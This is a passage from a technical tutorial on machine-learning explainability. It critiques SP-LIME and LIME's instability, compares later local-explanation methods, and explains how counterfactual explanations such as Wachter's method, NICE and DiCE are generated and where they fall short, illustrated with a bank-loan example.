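Coverage also does not measure how many instances each pick represents. Suppose all the weights are 1, and the explanations of 96 applications list income and debt, while those of four others list late payments and age. With a budget of two, SP-LIME shows one application of each kind. This is useful for finding unusual behaviour, but a reader could conclude that late payments and age decide half the cases. Printing beside each pick the number of applications with similar explanations would prevent this mistake.

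An SP-LIME summary leaves out interactions between features for two reasons. LIME's linear model gives each feature a single weight, and coverage counts features one at a time. If one explanation lists the loan amount and another lists the collateral, the score counts both as covered, even though neither explanation shows that collateral reverses the effect of the amount. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) describes decision trees as a typical alternative to the linear model. A tree can represent such an interaction, but SP-LIME would then need columns for combinations of features and more picks to cover them.

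SP-LIME counts a weight in full even if the linear model behind it fits badly. To test LIME against known answers, Ribeiro and colleagues trained logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten features for any instance. LIME recovered more than 90% of these features on average. A black box that combines hundreds of features is harder to explain with ten, and the auditor has no list of correct features to check the explanation against.

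Greedy selection can make errors in the fits more prominent in the summary than they are in the pool. It favours explanations with features that the earlier picks lack, and they usually lack a feature that entered only one explanation by chance. The square root in the importance formula adds to this by raising small weights, so a feature with a weight of 0.01 in one explanation and zero in the rest gets an importance of 0.1.

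Once the picks cover every feature, further picks are arbitrary because none can raise the score. This is unlikely with a vocabulary of thousands of words, but it happens quickly with tables. Suppose a table has 11 features and each explanation lists five. The first pick covers five features and each useful pick after it adds at least one, so at most seven picks can raise the score, and three may be enough to cover every feature. The auditor should print the gain from each pick and treat any pick with zero gain as a random example.

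### Why LIME's explanations change between runs

LIME alters the instance at random, so two runs on the same prediction usually give different weights. *S-LIME* (2021) reports a test on breast cancer data with a random forest of 500 trees. The researchers explained one prediction 100 times. Each run used 1,000 altered versions of the instance, and the lasso chose five features. Only three features appeared consistently, and the others varied considerably. The paper attributes this variation to the random sampling and adds that the lasso makes spurious features more likely.

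This instability could change most of SP-LIME's picks from one run to the next, even if the model and the pool stay the same. Suppose the three stable features are the same for most instances, as they might be in a table with a few dominant features. The first pick covers them, and every later gain in coverage comes from features that change with the random seed.

More altered versions would reduce the noise, but the number needed is hard to know in advance. *The Query Channel* (2026) derives a minimum from information theory. Identifying which k of d features matter takes log₂(d choose k) bits, or about 54 bits for ten words out of 200. Dividing this by the most information one query to the black box can provide gives the minimum number of queries. If a query provides at most 0.01 bits, LIME needs more than 5,400 altered versions, slightly above the package's default of 5,000. Exceeding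 the minimum doesn't guarantee a stable explanation.

Many of the altered versions contribute almost nothing. *Green LIME* (2025) notes that some lie so far from the instance that their weight is close to zero, yet the black box must still make a prediction for each one. Averaging several runs makes the result steadier but multiplies the number of predictions needed. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of LIME's variants, describes methods that sample more selectively. US-LIME concentrates on altered versions near the decision boundary, and SS-LIME replaces words with similar ones instead of deleting them, so that the altered text still makes sense.

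### How the kernel width changes the explanation

Fixing the random seed makes a run repeatable, but the result still depends on the kernel width σ. *OptiLIME* (2020) finds that explanations are more stable with a wider kernel but fit the model less closely. A smooth curve looks almost straight over a short distance, so a linear model fits best in a small neighbourhood. But the altered versions of the input there hardly differ from each other, which makes it difficult to estimate a slope.

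A kernel that is too narrow also worsens the fit. *s-LIME* (2022), a different method from the S-LIME of 2021, shows this with a random forest trained on wine data. The paper gives LIME's default width for tables as 0.75 and finds no justification for that value. At a width of 0.1, every coefficient in the explanation was zero, probably because an altered version at a distance of 1 then has a kernel weight of exp(−100). When nearly all the kernel weights are that small, errors in the fit add almost nothing to the loss, so the penalty on large coefficients pushes them all to zero. An auditor who saw this explanation could wrongly conclude that none of the features mattered.

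The kernel width matters more near the decision boundary. *Locally Invariant Explanations* (2022) examines a model with two features, only one of which affects the output. One class occupies a band in the middle, with the other class on both sides. Well away from the band, kernel widths of 1 and 2 gave stable weights. Near its edges, the weight of the relevant feature differed significantly between the two widths. SP-LIME would treat the feature as covered at either width, but the feature's importance would change. For the bank, a small difference could have changed the decision on applications near the boundary.

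*An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) found that widening the kernel changed the explanations very little when the black box was linear, because a linear model has the same slopes everywhere. Using few altered versions of the text still made the explanations much more variable.

There is no accepted way to choose the width for real data. *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations* (2024) tested LIME on simulated data with a known structure, and smaller widths recovered that structure more clearly. The number of bins also affected the result. This comparison isn't possible with a real model, whose structure nobody knows in advance. According to *BayLIME* (2020), the best available strategy is to try several widths and see whether the explanations make sense, which can introduce bias. An auditor who expects income to matter may stop at the first width whose explanation shows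 that it does. It would be safer to choose a range of widths beforehand and report how much the weights change within it.

### Later ways to choose local explanations

Most later methods replace feature coverage with a more direct aim, such as choosing explanations that accurately predict the black box's outputs. This requires a rule for which explanation applies to a new instance, and SP-LIME has none. Anyone who compares SP-LIME with these methods must therefore add a rule, and a poor result for SP-LIME may be partly due to that rule.

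Gao, Wang and colleagues, in *Learning Groupwise Explanations for Black-Box Models*, fit a small number of linear models together with the regions where they apply. Their method, GIME, starts by clustering the instances and fitting one linear model to each cluster. It then alternates between adjusting the regions to suit the linear models and refitting the models to the new regions, to reduce the prediction error over the whole dataset. For a model that predicts cars' fuel consumption, it found four groups: Japanese cars, European cars, American cars with many cylinders, and American cars with few.

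The researchers compared GIME with SP-LIME's selection and with a simpler method that clusters LIME explanations and averages each cluster. They altered test instances slightly and measured how well the explanations predicted the black box's outputs. For text, the results table gives the share of cases in which the explanation and the black box agreed on the class. For tabular data, it gives the root mean square error, where lower is better.

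| Dataset | Measure | SP-LIME | Averaged clusters | GIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Agreement | 66.6% | 73.9% | 77.4% |
| Subjective and objective sentences | Agreement | 66.4% | 75.9% | 76.8% |
| Newsgroup posts | Agreement | 67.2% | 77.0% | 80.8% |
| Fuel consumption | Error | 0.415 | 0.368 | 0.127 |
| Wine quality | Error | 0.372 | 0.346 | 0.236 |
| Crime in communities | Error | 0.532 | 0.515 | 0.240 |

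Even the simple averages beat SP-LIME on all six datasets. Gao and colleagues were fair to SP-LIME in one respect: they tried three rules for matching explanations to new instances and kept the one that worked best on validation data. But each explanation for the tabular data had five features. The fuel data have only seven, so at most three of SP-LIME's four picks could have raised its coverage. On the wine data, which have 11 features, at most seven of its ten picks could have. The remaining picks were arbitrary, and the comparison included no random picks, which might have shown how much this mattered.

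GIME's output is also less like an explanation by example, because each linear model describes a region instead of a real instance. In a test, five people correctly predicted the black box's output more often with GIME's explanations than with those from three other methods, but SP-LIME was not one of the three.

*Equi-explanation Maps* (Chowdhury, Rahimi and Allan, 2022) describes E-Map, a method that divides the feature space into boxes. It computes explanations at the corners of a box, splits the box if they differ by more than a set amount, and later merges boxes with similar explanations. Averaged over four classifiers, E-Map agreed with the black box on 86% of sampled points for heart disease and 88% for diabetes. SP-LIME's four picks, each applied to the points nearest to it, agreed on 49% and 56%.

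With two classes, 49% is about what tossing a coin would achieve. But the test put SP-LIME at a disadvantage. Chowdhury and colleagues sampled points evenly across the range of each feature, which can produce combinations of values that no patient has. They also report using all the input features in the explanations, so SP-LIME's choice of examples may have been arbitrary. E-Map's predictions were better, but by the researchers' count it presents about five times as many numbers to the reader. Their study with ten students compared E-Map with a rule-based method instead of SP-LIME.

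Mansouri, Benkabou and colleagues try to preserve the similarities between explanations in *CoSP* (2023). They compress the table of LIME weights into a smaller one in which similar explanations stay close together, and give each instance a residual that measures how badly it fits. CoSP picks the instances with the smallest residuals. Because it ranks instances individually, it could pick two typical applications with nearly identical explanations, which SP-LIME's coverage score discourages.

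Mansouri and colleagues repeated the 2016 experiment with simulated users, again on book and DVD reviews. CoSP led to the right choice of classifier most often, followed by SP-LIME and then random picks. This supports the original result, but the experiment uses the same design and so has the same bias towards methods that reveal artificial features. Mansouri and colleagues also see it as an advantage that CoSP's top words for each class included no artificial features. If the classifier relied on those features, leaving them out would hide the fault the auditor is looking for.

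*ExplainReduce*, which covers instances instead of features, has three versions. The first maximises the share of instances that the chosen local models predict within an error limit, the second minimises the average error, and the third gives both aims equal weight. All three use greedy selection and have the same 63% guarantee, though for the second version it applies to the reduction in error instead of the error itself.

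The developers tested the method on 12 datasets. Five local models chosen from 500 often predicted held-out instances about as well as all 500 together. Every version of the method beat random selection, and the third version matched or beat SP-LIME's selection. These were separate comparisons, so they don't show whether SP-LIME beat random selection. There seems to be no direct test of that from 2025 or 2026.

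Some of the results also make it unclear whether local explanations were needed. On census income data, a single linear model for the whole dataset predicted held-out instances more accurately than the full set of local models. The single model stayed within the error limit for only about 60% of instances, so it probably made smaller errors on average but exceeded the limit slightly on more instances.

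### Checks to run on a summary

The auditor can start by repeating the procedure about ten times with different random seeds. She should keep the pool fixed at first, so that any differences come from LIME's sampling, and then draw new pools. Two runs may pick different applications and still show the same features, which does little harm. If an important feature appears in some summaries but not others, she should increase the number of altered versions before drawing conclusions from a summary. Repeating the procedure with half and double the kernel width will show how much the summary depends on that setting.

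She should also compare the picks with random ones, by drawing 100 random sets of the same size from the pool and measuring how well each set predicts the model's output on held-out applications. Coverage is the wrong measure for this comparison because SP-LIME selects for coverage and will nearly always score higher. If SP-LIME predicts no better than the average random set, its summary may still be useful as a list of features, but there is little reason to treat the chosen applications as representative.

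To test how well an SP-LIME summary predicts a bank's model, an analyst can match each held-out application to the nearest example SP-LIME picked, apply that example's linear model, and compare the result with the bank model's output. This requires the linear model's intercept as well as the weights that LIME displays. The level of agreement should be compared with a simple baseline, because if the bank's model refuses 80% of applications, a summary that always implies refusal will agree with it 80% of the time. A single linear model fitted to the bank model's outputs is a stronger baseline. Counting the applications matched to each example will also show how much of the data that example represents.

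A more direct test is to plant a fault. The developer can add an artificial feature like those in the 2016 experiment, retrain the model, confirm that it uses the feature, and check whether the feature appears in the summary. Repeating this with features that affect smaller and smaller groups would show how rare a fault can be before SP-LIME misses it.

The model's errors need a separate summary. SP-LIME doesn't use the recorded outcomes, so its score doesn't favour wrong predictions over right ones. If the model is wrong on 50 of 1,000 applications, a random set of six has a 73% chance of containing no errors, and SP-LIME may do no better. The auditor can run it separately on wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals, using past loans with known outcomes. She may have no outcomes for applications the bank refused, because nobody knows whether those applicants would have repaid.

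The auditor should read these errors together with their explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a study in which people looked at many mistakes on the newsgroup data without noticing the data's serious problems. She should also list the held-out applications where the summary mispredicts the model's output, including those the model got right. If most of them come from one region or age band, the summary fails to describe how the model treats that group, and she should run SP-LIME on that group separately.

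## Generating counterfactual examples

A counterfactual example shows the refused applicant what would have to be different for her application to be approved. Many altered versions of the application would be approved, so a method needs a rule for choosing among them and a way to search for the best one.

### The objective

In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed the formula that many later methods extend. They wrote during a debate about whether European data protection law gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions, and they wanted a kind of explanation that a company could give without revealing how its model works. In their example, a bank tells an applicant who earns £30,000 that it would have offered her a loan if she had earned £45,000.

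For a model f, an instance x and a target output y′, the counterfactual is the x′ that solves:

min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The term (f(x′) − y′)² is the squared gap between the model's output and the target, and d(x, x′) is the distance between the altered instance and the original. The number λ sets how heavily the gap counts. Training adjusts a model's weights to fit the data, whereas this search keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input, so the same optimisers work for both. The search runs as follows:

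1. Start from a random x′ and a small λ.
2. Adjust x′ to make the whole expression as small as possible.
3. If the output is still too far from the target, raise λ and repeat step 2.
4. Run the search again from other random starts and keep the best result, because a single run can get stuck.

Suppose one feature has to rise by 1 unit to reach the target, the output rises by the same amount as the feature, and d is the size of the change. The best x′ is then 1 − 1/(2λ) units above the original, which is 0.5 when λ is 1, 0.9 when λ is 5 and 0.99 when λ is 50. As λ grows, the counterfactual gets closer to the target but never reaches it. If the target is the approval threshold itself, the bank could show the applicant a record that would still be refused. A developer can avoid this by aiming slightly past the threshold and checking the final record with the model.

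### How the distance measure decides the explanation

Wachter and colleagues tried several distance measures on data about American law students. A small neural network predicted each student's first-year grades from race, undergraduate grade average and law school entrance exam score, with 0 meaning average. They asked what would have to change for the prediction to be exactly 0. One student's prediction was 0.17, slightly above average.

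| Distance | Grade average | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| (Original record) | 3.1 | 39.0 |
| Euclidean on the raw values | 1.5 | 38.4 |
| Euclidean, each feature divided by its standard deviation | 3.0 | 34.0 |
| Absolute, each feature divided by its median absolute deviation | 3.1 | 34.0 |

The model and the student are the same in every row, but grades appear to matter under the raw distance and the exam appears to matter under the scaled distances. On the raw scales, a fall of 1.6 in the grade average and 0.6 in the exam score is a distance of only 1.7, while a five-point fall in the exam score is a distance of 5. But grade averages vary over a few points and exam scores over dozens, so losing 1.6 grade points is a drastic change. An early version of the paper had a more extreme case, a student with an exam score of 36 and a grade average of 3.9. The raw distance gave a counterfactual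 with an exam score of 38.2 and a grade average of 1.2, while scaling by the standard deviation gave 32.3 and 3.8.

Even after scaling, Euclidean distance spreads a change over several features. Suppose the applicant needs 5 more points on the bank's score, and that each unit of income adds 2 points and each unit of savings adds 1. Euclidean distance is smallest when income rises by 2 units and savings by 1. The sum of the absolute changes is smallest when income rises by 2.5 units and savings stay the same. When changes are squared, a small first step in any feature adds almost nothing to the sum, so the minimum involves moving every feature that helps. With absolute differences, each unit of change adds the same amount, so the whole change goes to the feature that raises the score most per unit. Absolute distance therefore gives sparser counterfactuals, meaning ones that alter fewer features.

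The median absolute deviation (MAD) only sets the scale. It is the median distance of a feature's values from their own median, and outliers hardly affect it. For incomes of $20,000, $30,000, $40,000, $50,000 and $1 million, the MAD is $10,000 and the standard deviation is about $386,000. A $20,000 raise therefore counts as 2 units when scaled by the MAD but only 0.05 when scaled by the standard deviation, so with the standard deviation, a single millionaire in the data could make large raises look trivial. If more than half the records share the same value, the MAD is zero, and the program needs another way to scale that feature.

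With absolute distance scaled by the MAD, the grade average stayed the same for all five students that Wachter and colleagues list. But this scaling doesn't account for effort, since one MAD of income counts as much as one MAD of savings even if one is much harder to obtain.

### A real neighbour or a generated point

The search can return a record that no applicant has ever submitted. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) uses the nearest unlike neighbour instead, because a training record is always realistic. Its formula selects the nearest training example whose recorded label differs from the model's prediction for the applicant. If the model misclassifies that neighbour, both people receive the same prediction, so the neighbour isn't a counterfactual.

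*NICE* (2021), short for nearest instance counterfactual explanations, avoids this problem by accepting only neighbours that the model correctly places in the other class. It then looks for a counterfactual closer to the applicant. If her nearest approved neighbour differs from her in income, debt, job type and years at her address, the method makes four copies of her application, each with one of the neighbour's values. It keeps the best copy and stops if the model approves it. Otherwise, it tries adding each remaining value to that copy, and repeats the process until the model approves one. The search can't fail, because copying all four values reproduces the neighbour, and it needs at most 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 calls to the model.

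According to *counterfactuals* (2023), which describes an R package, NICE finds the neighbour by adding up the differences in each feature. It divides numerical differences by the feature's range and counts each mismatched category as 1. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) lists versions of NICE that favour few changes, a short distance or realism. The user has to choose between them because mixing the features of two real people can produce a combination that nobody has, such as one person's job with the other's income.

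Keane and Smyth found that close unlike neighbours are scarce, so their method in *A Few Good Counterfactuals* (2021) reuses the few that exist. It collects pairs of real cases that have different classes and differ on at most two features. For a new applicant, it finds the pair whose refused member is most like her and copies the approved member's values for those one or two features into her application. If the model still refuses the application, the method tries the values of other approved cases nearby. The resulting counterfactual is sparse by design, but the method depends on finding a suitable pair.

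### Gradient, black-box and exact search

Wachter and colleagues used gradients to find counterfactuals. Gradients measure how the output responds to a small change in each feature. This is efficient for neural networks but fails for tree ensembles, such as random forests, which banks often use for tabular data. A tree's output stays constant until a feature crosses a threshold and then jumps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere.

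NICE and DANCE need only black-box access. Bobek, Bałec and Nalepa (2026), in *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints*, built DANCE around an optimiser that proposes new candidates resembling the best ones so far. *CounterFlowNet* (2026) also distinguishes methods that train a generator once and then produce a counterfactual for any instance in a single pass, which saves time when a bank has thousands of refusals to explain.

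None of these methods guarantees the nearest counterfactual. Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2026), in *Counterfactual Maps*, point out that approximate searches can return a counterfactual much farther away than necessary, or find none when one exists. The applicant might hear that she needs $10,000 more income when $4,000 would do, or get no suggestion at all.

For a tree ensemble, an algorithm can find the nearest counterfactual exactly, because the trees divide the input space into boxes with a constant output in each. Suppose the applicant earns $38,000 and has debts of $14,000. One approval box covers incomes of at least $45,000 with debts up to $20,000, and another covers incomes of at least $35,000 with debts up to $10,000. In absolute distance, the first box is $7,000 away and the second is $4,000 away, so the nearest counterfactual keeps her income the same and cuts her debts to $10,000.

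A large forest has too many boxes to check one by one for every applicant. Older exact methods solve a new optimisation problem for each query, which is slow. Khouna and colleagues extract the boxes once, group nearby ones, and enclose each group in a larger box. If the best counterfactual so far is $4,000 away and a group's enclosing box is $6,000 away, the program can skip that group because nothing in it can be closer than $6,000. For forests of 100 trees with a depth of five, each query took from a few milliseconds to a few tens of milliseconds.

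The preparation can require a lot of computation, because in the worst case the number of boxes grows exponentially with the depth of the ensemble. It also requires access to the trees, so an outside auditor couldn't do it. The guarantee applies only to the distance measure that the user chose. If that measure is poor, even an exact search would give the law student the wrong emphasis.

### Limits on which features may change

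Without limits on how features can change, the nearest counterfactual can be absurd. *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, 2020) introduced DiCE, a widely used method, and tested it on a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. One counterfactual for an unmarried 22-year-old woman who had finished high school was a married 65-year-old man with a master's degree.

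DiCE lets the user list the features that may change, set a permitted range for each, and give more weight to features that are harder to change. Categorical features need separate handling. When Wachter and colleagues let race vary as a continuous number, their search returned values such as 0.1 and 0.2, which match no category. They then ran the search once with race fixed at each permitted value and kept the result closest to the original input.

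The counterfactuals also revealed that the model's predictions depended on race. The two Black students in the table would have received an average prediction if they had scored higher on the exam and been white. In a counterfactual generated by DiCE, a model for bail decisions would have released one defendant if he had been Caucasian. People can't change their race, so a bank would normally hold it fixed when generating explanations for customers. But that hides the evidence an auditor most needs, so auditors should run a separate search in which protected features can change.

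Ranges and frozen features constrain each feature separately, so they can't rule out a counterfactual in which someone gains a doctorate without getting older. DANCE, a method by Bobek and colleagues, lets an expert specify how features are connected or estimates the connections from data. A linear link forces one feature to move when another does, and a conditional link makes some combinations improbable or impossible. DANCE penalizes counterfactuals for breaking these links, as well as for being far from the original example, changing many features or resembling each other. Bobek and colleagues treat the links as conditions for plausibility and don't claim that one feature causes the other.

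### Staying near real data

Limits set by hand exclude only the implausible records that someone anticipated, so most methods that aim for realism learn from the data what a plausible record looks like. In *CEL*, Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026) compared 14 methods on 18 datasets, using the same models and data splits throughout. Most of the methods for single instances achieved perfect validity, so distance, sparsity and realism distinguish them better. To measure realism, the researchers trained a separate model to estimate how common records like the counterfactual are within the target class.

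One approach is to make the search favour realistic records. Some methods use an autoencoder, a network trained to compress records and rebuild them, and penalise candidates that it rebuilds badly. Prototype-guided search also favours candidates close to a typical example of the target class, so the applicant's record moves towards ordinary approvals instead of the nearest point on the decision boundary. FACE, which Poyiadzi and colleagues introduced in 2020, looks for a real record that the applicant could reach by short steps through well-populated parts of the data. All of these methods depend on how well the data cover people like her, so a member of a small group may get a counterfactual that is far from her own record.

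A record can also resemble the data overall and still be impossible. In *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations via Denial Constraints*, Asael, Deutch and colleagues (2026) instead use denial constraints, which are explicit rules that forbid a combination of values within one record or between two. For example, no Manhattan property in their data has more than four bedrooms. Another rule is that a condo with more bedrooms and more bathrooms than another can't have a smaller floor area. Software can find many of these rules automatically.

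Their method has four steps:

1. Generate several counterfactuals with DiCE, ignoring the rules.
2. Move each one to the nearest record that obeys every rule, using a constraint solver.
3. Check the model's output. If it has reverted to the original class, start again from the new record.
4. Once there are enough valid records, pick a varied set of them close to the original.

One example is a Manhattan condo of 679 square feet, with one bedroom and one bathroom, which a model values below $1 million. DiCE suggested enlarging it to 1,750 square feet without adding rooms. The data include a condo with three bedrooms and two bathrooms in only 704 square feet, so the rules cap the one-bedroom condo at 704 square feet. At that size, the model still values it below $1 million. After another round, the method returned a condo with 1,568 square feet, one bedroom and three bathrooms.

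The rules are useful in this example, but they have limits. They allow a one-bedroom condo with three bathrooms, which is odd. They also forbid a one-bedroom condo of 750 square feet, which would be ordinary, because of one unusually small home. Asael and colleagues accept that overly specific rules narrow the choice, and note that experts can add more rules.

| Dataset | DiCE counterfactuals that broke at least one rule |
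|---|---|
| Adult income | 100% |
| New York housing | 97.1% |
| Tax (synthetic) | 100% |
| Census income | 55.9% |

Their own method broke none of the rules, but only because they scored it with the rules it enforces. For the census data, they used a random sample of 200 of the 2,566 rules that the software found, so the method's counterfactuals may break some of the others. They also tested four methods from another library that try to account for plausibility. On the adult income data, every valid record these methods produced broke at least one rule. The test was small, with at most ten people per method, but it suggests that a record can be statistically close to the data and still not make sense.

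Making counterfactuals realistic usually moves them further from the original. The counterfactuals that obeyed the rules were less than 10% further from the original than DiCE's on two datasets and up to about 31% further on the census data. On the housing data they were closer, because DiCE had overshot. Asael and colleagues also tried replacing each unrealistic candidate with the nearest real record. Where some features had to stay fixed, this failed in 10% to 20% of cases, and on three datasets it moved the candidates much further than the solver did.

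How realistic a counterfactual should be depends on who will use it. An applicant needs a record that a person could have. A developer looking for faults may learn more from an implausible record, since the model does give the changed output for it.

### Several counterfactuals at once

A single counterfactual may ask for the one thing the applicant can't do, while another route to approval goes unmentioned. Wachter and colleagues suggested keeping the different results that come from different random starts. Nothing stops those results from being nearly identical, so DiCE searches for k counterfactuals together and rewards them for being different. It minimises:

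(1/k) Σ yloss(f(cᵢ), y) + (λ₁/k) Σ dist(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ det(K)

Here c₁ to cₖ are the counterfactuals, yloss penalises those that miss the desired class y, and dist is the distance. The matrix K has entries Kᵢⱼ = 1/(1 + dist(cᵢ, cⱼ)), which are 1 for identical counterfactuals and fall towards 0 as they move apart. Its determinant, det(K), is the diversity score.

For two counterfactuals at distance d, the determinant is 1 − 1/(1 + d)². It is 0 when they are identical, 0.75 at a distance of 1 and about 0.94 at a distance of 3. The determinant can't exceed 1, so moving them further apart adds very little to it. Mothilal and colleagues set λ₁ to 0.5 and λ₂ to 1. With these values, moving the pair from a distance of 1 to 3 is worthwhile only if it adds less than about 0.38 to their average distance from the applicant.

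With three or more counterfactuals, the determinant has an advantage over the average distance between them. If two are identical and the third is far away, the average distance could be large, but the determinant is 0 because two rows of the table are the same. The determinant therefore pushes the search to separate the duplicates.

DiCE replaces the squared loss that Wachter and colleagues use for the output with a hinge loss, which falls to zero once the probability of the desired class reaches about 0.73. The counterfactuals then lie somewhat beyond the threshold of 0.5, but the loss does not push them further. If the target were a probability of 1, a squared loss would keep pushing the applicant towards certain approval and require larger changes than she needs.

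Each search starts from random values, so it can leave small, unnecessary differences in many features. DiCE finishes by restoring numerical features to their original values one at a time, as long as the counterfactual's predicted class stays the same. It does this only for small differences, so large unnecessary changes can remain.

Mothilal and colleagues tested their method, DiCE, on 500 instances from each of four datasets. Nearly all of its counterfactuals were valid and distinct, even when they requested ten per instance. When they ran separate searches from random starting points instead, the share of valid and distinct results generally fell as they requested more. On bail data with only one numerical feature, no comparison method could produce more than six. DiCE's counterfactuals were further from the original instances because of their greater variety.

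They also tested whether a set of counterfactuals shows where the model's decision boundary lies. A simple program classified nearby points by whether they were closer to the original input or to one of at most ten counterfactuals. It matched the model about as often as LIME's linear explanations did, although each of those was built from 5,000 samples. The program simulates a reader who generalises by similarity, but whether people do this would need to be tested with people.

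### Why adversarial examples share the mathematics

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. In the standard case, a neural network assigns a photograph to a different class after changes too faint to see. Wachter and colleagues call an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name", and the methods for finding both look for the smallest change that alters the output.

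Researchers disagree about what separates counterfactual explanations from adversarial examples. Wachter and colleagues point to the distance measure, since attacks tend to make tiny changes to many variables and explanations should change only a few. They add that the altered photographs seem to lie just outside the space of real images. Browne and Swift, in *Semantics and explanation* (2020), treat the two as formally equivalent and ask why only one of them seems to explain anything. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (2020) summarises their answer as being that the mathematics is the same for pixels and for meaningful features, and the difference is whether anyone can express the change in human terms. "Earn £15,000 more" can be expressed this way, unlike a pattern of noise across a photograph.

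*Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020), a review, stresses that adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations have different aims. An attacker wants a change that nobody notices, while a person seeking an explanation wants a short list of changes. The review mentions an exception, attacks that alter a single pixel, so a small number of changes doesn't by itself distinguish an explanation from an attack. Realism doesn't distinguish them either, since some methods in both fields keep their results close to real data, as *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (2021) notes.

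A better test is probably whether the model's new output is correct. An adversarial example must cause a mistake, such as labeling a panda as another animal, while a counterfactual may cause either a mistake or a reasonable response to a real difference. Anyone can check the label on a photograph by looking, but nobody knows whether an altered loan applicant would repay. If a trivial change to one entry turns a refusal into an approval, the altered record may be good news for the applicant and also a sign to the developer that the model is easy to manipulate.

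### What follows from one counterfactual

A counterfactual has a clear advantage over a LIME explanation because it reports an actual output of the model, which anyone with black-box access can confirm with a single query, whereas LIME's weights only approximate the model. But the query confirms only a narrow fact. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) show exactly how narrow by listing properties an explanation might have and proving which ones can hold together.

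One approach distinguishes necessary reasons, which are values of the instance without which the output would differ, from sufficient reasons, which are values that would produce a different output. For example, a classifier decides where to take a friend. It chooses the beach on hot days. It chooses the mountains if the day is mild and the friend likes climbing, or if it is freezing and she likes skiing. Otherwise, it chooses the cinema.

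| Type of reason | What must be true | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Global necessary | Every instance without these values gets a different output | "Hot", for the beach |
| Local necessary | Replacing exactly these values in this instance changes the output, whatever the new values are | "Mild", for a climber on a mild day |
| Global sufficient | Every instance with these values gets a different output | "Hot", against the cinema |
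| Sceptical sufficient | This instance has none of these values, and every instance that has them gets a different output | "Hot", for a reader on a freezing day |
| Credulous sufficient | Putting these new values into this instance changes the output | "Skiing", for a reader on a freezing day |

On a freezing day, a friend who likes reading goes to the cinema. If she had liked skiing, she would have gone to the mountains, so "skiing" is a valid counterfactual. But a skier on a mild day also goes to the cinema. The change works only in freezing weather, a condition the counterfactual omits.

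Amgoud and Cooper prove that every method that looks for the closest instance with a different output, including those of Wachter and colleagues and DiCE, returns credulous sufficient reasons. The bank's statement about an income of £45,000 therefore covers only the applicant's own record with its income changed to that amount. It doesn't follow that the model would approve her at £50,000, or that it approves other people who earn £45,000. The statement also implies that no closer record gets a different output, but only if the search was exact.

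Stronger reasons are harder to obtain and to check. Amgoud and Cooper prove that no method can supply a sceptical sufficient reason for every instance, although a credulous one always exists. If ten other features have four possible values each, confirming by brute force that an income band always leads to approval takes about a million queries.

Amgoud and Cooper think necessary reasons match people's preferences better, because they are short and cover many possible changes at once. They base this on earlier research in cognitive science and didn't test it with users. Necessary reasons would be rare for a bank that records income to the nearest dollar, because income is a local necessary reason only if every other income would change the decision, including one that is a dollar higher. Grouping incomes into a few bands would make such reasons more likely, but they would then depend on where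 the bands begin and end.

A counterfactual also does not rank the features by importance. Suppose a bank gives 6 points for a clean repayment record, 3 for a high income and 2 for five years in the same job, and approves anyone with at least 5. An applicant with only the high income has 3 points and is rejected. Five years in her job would bring her to 5, and if this is the closest change, it becomes the counterfactual. It then changes the feature worth the fewest points and leaves out the repayment record, which is worth the most. It also leaves her income unchanged, although without that income she would have only 2 points, even after five years in her job.

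Conversely, changing the most important feature may not be enough, as Mothilal and colleagues warn. If the bank required 10 points, a clean record would bring her only to 9. The law-school data provide a real example of an influential feature that stays the same. Race changes in the Black students' counterfactuals, so the model clearly uses it, but it doesn't change in the white students'. An auditor who saw only the white students' explanations could easily conclude that race played no part.

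## Judging whether a person can rely on a counterfactual

Suppose a bank tells a refused applicant that it would have approved her with an income of $45,000. She may take this to mean only that the model gives a different output when that one entry in her record is changed, which a single query can confirm. Or she may take it as advice that she will get the loan if she earns $45,000. Running the model on the altered record can't show whether that advice is good, because that depends on how she raises her income, what else changes when she does, and whether the bank still uses the same model by then.

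Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, list four assumptions behind such advice:

- A change in a feature corresponds to an action in the real world.
- The spread of values in the training data is enough to make different features comparable.
- The bank can ignore the rest of the person's life when it chooses an explanation.
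- The model stays the same over time, responds to each feature in one direction only, and has just two possible outcomes.

### From features to actions

Their main case has two features, income and length of employment. A new job may raise a person's income, but it resets the length of employment to zero. Waiting for a raise increases both. The counterfactual changes income alone, which neither action does.

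Suppose the bank gives one point for every $1,000 of income and four points for every year in the current job, and approves anyone with at least 60 points. The applicant has 52.

| Situation | Income | Years in job | Points | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current record | $40,000 | 3 | 52 | Refusal |
| Counterfactual | $48,000 | 3 | 60 | Approval |
| New job at the suggested income | $48,000 | 0 | 48 | Refusal |
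| One year's wait and a small raise | $44,000 | 4 | 60 | Approval |

If she takes a new job at $48,000, she has done what the bank suggested but ends up with fewer points than before. If she waits a year, she needs only half the raise. If the bank's letter mentions only income, she won't know that changing jobs could hurt her. The bank could prevent this by also listing the features that must stay the same.

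The second assumption matters because lenders have different data. One lender's data may equate a year in the job with $5,000 of income and a competitor's with $10,000, so the two could give the same person different advice. Neither figure measures how hard the change would be for her. If she could qualify either by working exhausting overtime for six months or by staying in her job for six months, she would probably prefer to wait.

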